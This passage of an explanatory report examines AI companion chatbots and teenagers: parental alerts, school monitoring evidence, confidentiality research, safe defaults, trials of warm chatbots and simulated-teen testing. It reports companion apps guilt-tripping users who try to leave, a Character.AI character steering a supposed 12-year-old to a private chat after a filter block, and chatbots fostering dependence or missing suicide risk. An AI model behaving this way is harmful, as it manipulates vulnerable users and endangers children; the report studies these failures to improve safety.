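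Finally, parental consent depends on the provider knowing the child's true age. If Leila signed up as a 19-year-old, the provider has no reason to look for her mother.

### What happened when schools watched pupils' accounts

American schools have years of experience with alerts about what young people write. Many pay a company to scan pupils' school accounts for signs of suicide risk, violence or bullying. Schools in Lawrence, Kansas, used Gaggle, whose employees check what its software flags before the company alerts a school.

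The Associated Press obtained the district's records and reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had alerted it to about 1,200 incidents in ten months. Gaggle's staff had already reviewed the alerts, but school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. In one case, the software flagged photography students' work as nudity, and the school called the students in before they could show that it wasn't. Reviewers at OpenAI and Meta face the same difficulty because, like Gaggle's staff, they don't know the child.

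Some alerts have had severe consequences. The same AP report describes how police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old and held the child overnight after software flagged an offensive joke in a school chat. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state mental health law. Nobody has shown how many of those children would otherwise have been harmed, so the figure could reflect lives saved, needless detentions or both.

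Most of the evidence of benefit comes from staff accounts. In a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, school staff described finding at-risk pupils they would otherwise have missed. RAND concluded that no research had comprehensively examined how such programs affect youth suicide.

There is more evidence about side effects, though it comes from surveys. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, found in 2021 that 58% of pupils in monitored schools agreed they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas online because of the monitoring. In its 2022 survey, 29% of LGBTQ pupils said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew, though several of those answers could refer to the same incident. When Durham, North Carolina, tried Gaggle, an LGBTQ advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family.

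Lawrence's false alarm rate probably doesn't apply to companions. School accounts contain many essays about war and *Romeo and Juliet*, while teenagers share more real confidences with companions (and do more role play), and newer language models are better at interpreting context. The surveys are more applicable because they concern how teenagers behave when they think an adult may find out. The effect could be stronger with companions, since people confide in them because they seem private. But school monitoring is compulsory, whereas ChatGPT's alerts work only if the teenager agrees to link accounts.

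Schools also have an advantage over AI companions because their alerts go first to a counsellor or teacher, who may know that the child is studying Shakespeare this term or that her father drinks.

### The case for alerts and the case for confidentiality

In Meta's announcement, Larry Magid, who runs the internet safety group ConnectSafely, accepts that teenagers have a right to privacy but says parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm. The strongest reason for alerts is that parents can take physical precautions, such as removing a weapon from the house. A chatbot can't do this, even if it repeats a helpline number 100 times, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did for Adam Raine.

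*AI Companions*, a guide for parents from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, says that some children seek advice from chatbots on personal issues they are uncomfortable asking their family about. Alerting their parents would embarrass most of these children, and it could endanger a child whose parent is violent.

Nobody has measured how many teenagers would stop confiding in AI companions if their parents might find out, but researchers have tested a similar question with doctors. In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 Californian high school students listen to a recording of a medical visit. When the doctor didn't mention confidentiality, 39% said they would disclose sensitive information about subjects such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 46.5% when the doctor promised it. Leaving out the promise therefore cut the share willing to disclose by about 16%. An imagined visit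 to a doctor is only a rough guide to what a teenager would tell a chatbot, so the real effect could be much larger or smaller.

Even so, the figure helps to show that the value of alerts depends on how often they get through. Suppose that 100 linked teenagers in danger would confide in a chatbot that sent no alerts, and that 16 of them stop when they learn that it sends them. If alerts get through for half of the other 84, then 42 parents find out. That may well justify losing the 16, who now get neither an alert nor a crisis number. If alerts get through for only one in 20, about four parents find out, but the 16 still stop confiding because they believe the alerts work. A provider that advertises an unreliable system therefore causes most of the harm of monitoring with little of the benefit.

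The case for routine summaries is weaker than the case for crisis alerts. In a study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds published in 2000, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that parents' knowledge of their children's lives came mainly from what the children chose to tell them, and much less from parents' efforts to track them. This suggests that a topic list is useful mostly if it starts a conversation, though the study was correlational and can't prove that surveillance fails. Meta advises parents to look at the list with their teenager.

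The law also gives children some claim to confidentiality from their parents. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child said in 2021 that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and in keeping with the child's evolving capacities. Under Britain's Children's Code, a service that lets parents monitor a child must show the child an obvious sign when the child is being monitored. Meta's shared topic list fits that rule better than an alert sent to parents without the teenager's knowledge.

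The company still has the conversations that parents can't see. While Character.AI was showing parents only screen time, it was preparing to auction users' chats, at first including those from minors' accounts. The opening bidder was a company formed the day before it bid, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

### Alerts that work for both kinds of home

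One way to protect confidences is to alert parents only when the danger is imminent, the trigger California has chosen. A 15-year-old who writes that he is gay and miserable would get a supportive reply, and his parents would hear nothing. The drawback is that parents also hear nothing about a slow decline. Meta, by contrast, sends alerts in ambiguous cases. That suits families in which a false alarm leads to an awkward talk but not punitive ones, and the provider usually can't tell which kind of family it is dealing with.

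The best argument for telling a child before alerting her parent is that she can say whether the alert would put her in danger. OpenAI already gives adults who use Trusted Contact this kind of notice. If the companion told Leila that it was about to notify her father, she could answer that he is the person she is afraid of. Otherwise the provider could learn this only by searching her past conversations. Without her answer, it is hard to apply California's exception for alerts that would risk serious harm to the child. Some teenagers would lie to stop the alert, and others would close the app. If Leila has said that she has already taken pills, the provider shouldn't wait for her reply.

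A teenager could also name a trusted adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. ChatGPT doesn't offer this option to the children who most need it. Its Trusted Contact feature is only for users aged 18 or over (19 in Korea), and a teenager can link to just one parent or guardian. Character.AI lets teenagers choose any adult they trust but doesn't alert that adult to a crisis. Letting teenagers choose who is alerted in a crisis wouldn't require new technology.

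Letting a child name a trusted adult to receive alerts would create a new risk, because a groomer could seek that role with a lonely child. Requiring a parent's approval would exclude most groomers but would also let an abusive parent block a safe relative, such as an aunt. Schools or child helplines could act as the contact instead, since a provider can verify an institution more easily than a family relationship. The contact should receive only a short notice, with no transcript and no control over the account.

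A direct link to a crisis line discloses the least about the child, and it works even if her home is violent or her parents never linked an account. If she refuses to use it, someone has to decide whether the danger justifies overriding her refusal.

Calling emergency services is the last resort. Meta says it is building this option for Meta AI, and that it made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services last year based on Facebook and Instagram posts. It hasn't said how many of those referrals involved someone who was actually in danger.

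A provider could use these designs in order. It would offer the counsellor first, since the child loses nothing by it. If she refused and the danger was serious, it would tell her and then contact the adult she had named, or a linked parent if she had named nobody and hadn't said that home was unsafe. It would call an ambulance only if her life was in immediate danger. The provider could take each step using the current conversation and a contact detail, without a weekly summary of what she talks about.

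## How far can safer design replace watching the child?

Some of the danger to children comes from the chatbot itself, and a provider can prevent much of it by stopping the companion from flirting, claiming to feel hurt or begging users to stay. The provider doesn't need to know a user's identity, age, risk score or history to do this, so it can apply these measures to everyone by default. Some laws already require several of them for minors. Parental alerts and crisis lines still matter once a child is in danger.

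| Default | How the provider does it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output check | Screens each reply before the user sees it | Judges the reply, not the child's state |
| No sexual or romantic role play | Training, instructions and an output check | Also removes harmless practice |
| No claims to be human or to have feelings | The same methods | People get attached to chatbots they know are artificial |
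| No pleas to stay | A plain goodbye, and no messages to draw users back | Attachment can grow without pleas |
| No persistent memory | Each conversation starts without the earlier ones | Hides a decline |
| Breaks | A timer | Short daily use can create attachment too |
| Crisis help for everyone | A permanent button on the screen | The child has to press it |

### Checking a reply before the child sees it

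Suppose Leila tells her companion that she is going to bed, and the model drafts the reply "Don't go, I get so lonely without you." Before the app shows it, a classifier scores the draft, together with the last few messages, for faults such as sexual content or pressure to stay. If a score is too high, the provider can either have the model write another reply or show a fixed one, such as "Good night." The provider can then delete the draft and the scores.

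Most chatbots display a reply word by word as the model produces it. Checking the whole reply before showing it makes the user wait. Checking it in pieces is faster, but a child may read half a sentence before the app removes it.

Blocking a message doesn't necessarily end the role play that produced it. Brinsa describes a test, quoted in a bankruptcy filing, in which Character.AI filtered a message during a sexual exchange with a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. The character, who had said he was 21, then tried to move the supposed child to a private chat. The provider should end the role play after such a block, or the model will continue the same story.

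Output checks work best when the model rarely writes an unacceptable draft. If one draft in 100 is unacceptable and the check catches 95% of those, a teenager who receives 2,000 replies a month would still see about one bad reply a month. If better training cuts the bad drafts to one in 1,000, she would see about one every ten months. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. In practice, an unusual role play that leads the model to write a bad draft may also cause the check to miss it.

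### Changing what the model tends to say

Developers typically refine a chatbot by asking people which of two replies they prefer, then training the model to produce more of the preferred kind. This rewards replies that please people immediately, as warm, flattering ones often do.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested what happens when people keep using a warm chatbot. They found a direction *v* in the internal numbers of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulating emotion or claiming lived experience. While the model was running, they replaced its internal state *h* with

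*h* + *λv*

where *λ* ranged from −1 (the coldest version) to 1 (the warmest), and 0 left the model unchanged. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, to talk to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings from a single conversation therefore overstate how much people will value warmth a month later. A developer could collect ratings after several weeks instead, or penalise behaviour such as guilt-tripping even when raters like it. Roeingh points out that the proposed EU KIDS Act doesn't expressly address training, although training can produce the behaviour the proposal tries to prevent.

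A provider can also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. This is much cheaper than retraining and takes effect at once, but the model may not follow the instructions consistently.

### Do companion features make people dependent?

The same trial gives the best evidence so far that a chatbot's manner affects attachment. People who used the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those who used the cold ones. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal, emotional topics or British politics, which allows a comparison of the effects of manner and subject.

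| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Warm versions compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Feeling comfortable disclosing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The subject of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as the chatbot's manner did. A provider can make its companion less clingy, but a lonely teenager may still come to rely on it because she brings it her problems. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a similar pattern in which people expressed dependence after confiding in a companion and receiving support.

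Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of developing dependency. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. One more person showed it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when warmth was combined with emotional topics. After a month, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. The pattern isn't a clinical diagnosis, and the study compared warm chatbots with deliberately cold ones, not ordinary ones.

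These results weaken the case for some popular default settings. A two-hour daily limit would never have interrupted anyone in this trial, yet attachment still grew. Letting the model access earlier conversations mostly didn't affect attachment or wellbeing, although people clearly noticed it, so turning memory off may do little to prevent dependence. Memory could matter more for a teenager who chats for hours a day over a year, but nobody has tested that.

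A smaller trial found less effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could miss a modest one. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

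The case for banning companions from pleading with users to stay is stronger. The same paper describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. These tactics significantly increased engagement, and it is hard to see what users would lose without them. The ban should also cover messages sent after the user has left. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, reports that the service sent users emails from new characters, encouraging them to chat more widely.

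Neither trial included minors. Randomly assigning 13-year-olds to a chatbot built to increase attachment would be hard to justify ethically, so the evidence about teenagers is mostly observational. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as written by teenagers about themselves. Some users described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot wasn't real. Reminding users that they are talking to an AI won't prevent that kind of guilt. People who post about such problems aren't typical users, so the posts can't show how common the problems are.

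### What strict limits would take away

Companions also help people, at least briefly. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about risks, cites research in which talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. This relief may not last. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month.

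Some benefits teenagers describe depend on features that strict defaults would remove. In the Reddit posts, one user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and realised that their gender assigned at birth didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to approach a crush. A third found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to explain it directly.

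A provider could keep much of this. A chatbot can help a 15-year-old girl plan what to say to a boy she likes without role-playing as him. It can write her a story about a frightened character without pretending to be the girl's boyfriend or mother. These limits would still disappoint some teenagers. A few posts describe happiness at being cared for by a character who acted as a mother.

### Character.AI removes open-ended chat

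Character.AI went further than these defaults. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day in the meantime. The change would affect about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The company said that regulators and others had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when "content controls work perfectly". If that concern is justified, output checks can't make a companion safe for teenagers, because the harm could come from the relationship rather than from any particular message. But the announcement cited no internal safety research, as Futurism's *Scratch That* noted, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had evidence of such harm.

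Teenagers could still make videos and streams with characters. They also got Stories, visual adventures in which the user chooses how the plot develops, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. A guided story gives a child fewer chances to confide in a character, which limits both the child's dependence on the character and the comfort the child can get from it.

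Many teenagers took the loss of their AI companions badly. One wrote of crying for days, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. In the Reddit posts, some users supported limits on sexual material but objected to losing everything else, including one who had relied on the app to manage their mental health. Researchers who had studied young people's creative uses of the service made a similar objection in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026). A provider that withdraws a companion could reduce distress by giving notice, letting users keep their stories and directing them to people who can help.

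Nobody appears to have published a count of where these users went. Some may have talked more to friends, while others may have moved to ChatGPT or a companion with weaker safeguards. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), another study of Reddit discussions, includes posts about moving from Character.AI to other platforms and about tools users built to make the move easier, but the posts don't show how many minors left. Other minors could have stayed by claiming to be adults. While the company was preparing the change, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users could easily enter a fake age. Character.AI then added age prediction, but has published no error rate for it.

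The company went bankrupt a year later, but it's unclear whether protecting teenagers contributed. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" without separating the effect of the removal. The business was already weak long before then. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that it had no revenue when investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023. After the removal, the company still had minors' old conversations and at first included them in the sale. To protect children's privacy, a provider that stops new chats also has to delete the old ones.

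### Testing with invented teenagers

Simulated minors let a provider test its chatbot without exposing a child to it or collecting a child's messages. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed example and tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations. Its method has four steps.

1. Clinicians write a scenario. It includes the teenager's age, situation and available support, an opening message, and facts that the teenager may reveal later. A second clinician checks that it sounds realistic.
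2. A language model plays the teenager. It writes short, casual messages that respond to the chatbot, for up to 20 exchanges.
3. At a key moment, the software copies the conversation and continues each copy differently. If the chatbot suggests telling a parent, the teenager agrees in one copy and refuses in another.
4. A second language model scores the chatbot on up to 22 criteria, such as whether it encouraged dependence or missed a sign of suicide risk.

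In copies of the same conversation, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points when the simulated teenager refused outside help. A chatbot that seems safe with a cooperative user may be much less safe with one who rejects every suggestion.

Other researchers build their personas differently. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) combined personality traits with interests to create test users. A lightly filtered model played them in five-turn conversations, too short for a relationship to develop. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), the researchers played the children themselves and chose conversations with noticeably different replies for child safety experts to assess. That is a good way to learn what experts consider a good reply, but not how often a chatbot gives one.

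A simulated child can differ from a real one in ways that affect the results. Clinicians rated the SAFE-Teen simulator as mostly or very realistic in all 12 of their assessments, but no teenagers checked its messages. Real teenagers may stop replying, test the chatbot with a joke or return three days later in a different mood. The scoring is uncertain too. The judging model usually agreed with clinicians about which criteria applied, but agreed less closely about whether a reply met them. That comparison covered only 58 cases.

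Most importantly, a simulated child can't become dependent. Tests with one can show that a chatbot encourages dependence, but not whether a real 14-year-old would become dependent or how that would affect her friendships. To find that out, researchers still need to study teenage volunteers, with parental consent and data protection.

### What a well-behaved chatbot still misses

Mock and colleagues ran every scenario with and without a system prompt for teenagers. The prompt stated that the user was 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to avoid romantic role play and emotional dependence, encourage support from trusted people, and direct anyone in immediate danger to crisis help. A provider could use the same instructions for every user without finding out anyone's age.

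| Failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding to indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

These rates are high partly because a chatbot failed a scenario if it failed in any of the copied conversations. The improvements are also less complete than they look, because even with the prompt, 67% of results on emotional dependence were only partly adequate and fewer than one in five fully met the standard.

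The prompt greatly reduced things the chatbot shouldn't do, but it didn't help the chatbot recognise a teenager who hinted at suicide. An output check misses such hints too. If Leila says she has given away her headphones and the companion replies "That was kind of you!", the reply contains nothing to block.

Better training might help, because the chatbots often had the information they needed. Where the researchers could examine a model's written reasoning, it identified a warning sign in the opening message as a safety concern 69% of the time, and mentioned the detail without connecting it to a risk another 30% of the time. When the reasoning identified the risk but didn't plan everything the situation required, replies still failed 58% of the time, compared with 14% when the plan was complete. A developer could train a model to ask the child about a worrying detail, which doesn't require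 storing a record.

Safety features that don't read a child's messages can do much less than those that do. A permanent crisis button works even if every classifier fails, and it reveals nothing about a child who doesn't press it. But it can't help a child who doesn't think she needs help or who has stopped noticing the button.

Turning memory off also hides a slow decline like Leila's, and the trial suggests it may do little to prevent dependence. Privacy is a better reason to leave memory off, since nobody can sell, leak or misuse a history that was never stored. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control what a companion remembers. Leila could then keep a note about her self-harm, but a child who wants to hide a decline would probably delete such a note.

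### Should adults get the same defaults?

Applying the same protections to everyone also protects the minors whom age checks miss. But adults should arguably be free to choose a romantic companion with a long memory, even if it isn't good for them. The trials give little reason to overrule that choice. A month with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on adults' wellbeing, although some people may be more vulnerable than the average participant.

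Adults could instead opt out of the defaults by proving their age. Most people would not need an age check, but those who want the riskier features would still face its drawbacks.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the American think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) opposes both age verification and blanket bans, and favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Adults would not have to verify their age under this approach, but providers would have to rely on stated ages or on parents to set up the controls, and many minors would get the adult features.

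Some of the defaults restrict adults more than others. An adult who says goodbye has already decided to leave, so a ban on guilt-tripping protects that choice. A rule against claiming to be human takes little away from ordinary conversation, and in fiction the app can display an AI label outside the story. Many adults want romance and memory, so those are the features worth offering to people who prove their age. Some teenagers will still get in with a parent's phone or a borrowed credential, which is a good reason for the adult version to keep the crisis button and the ban on pleading with users to stay.
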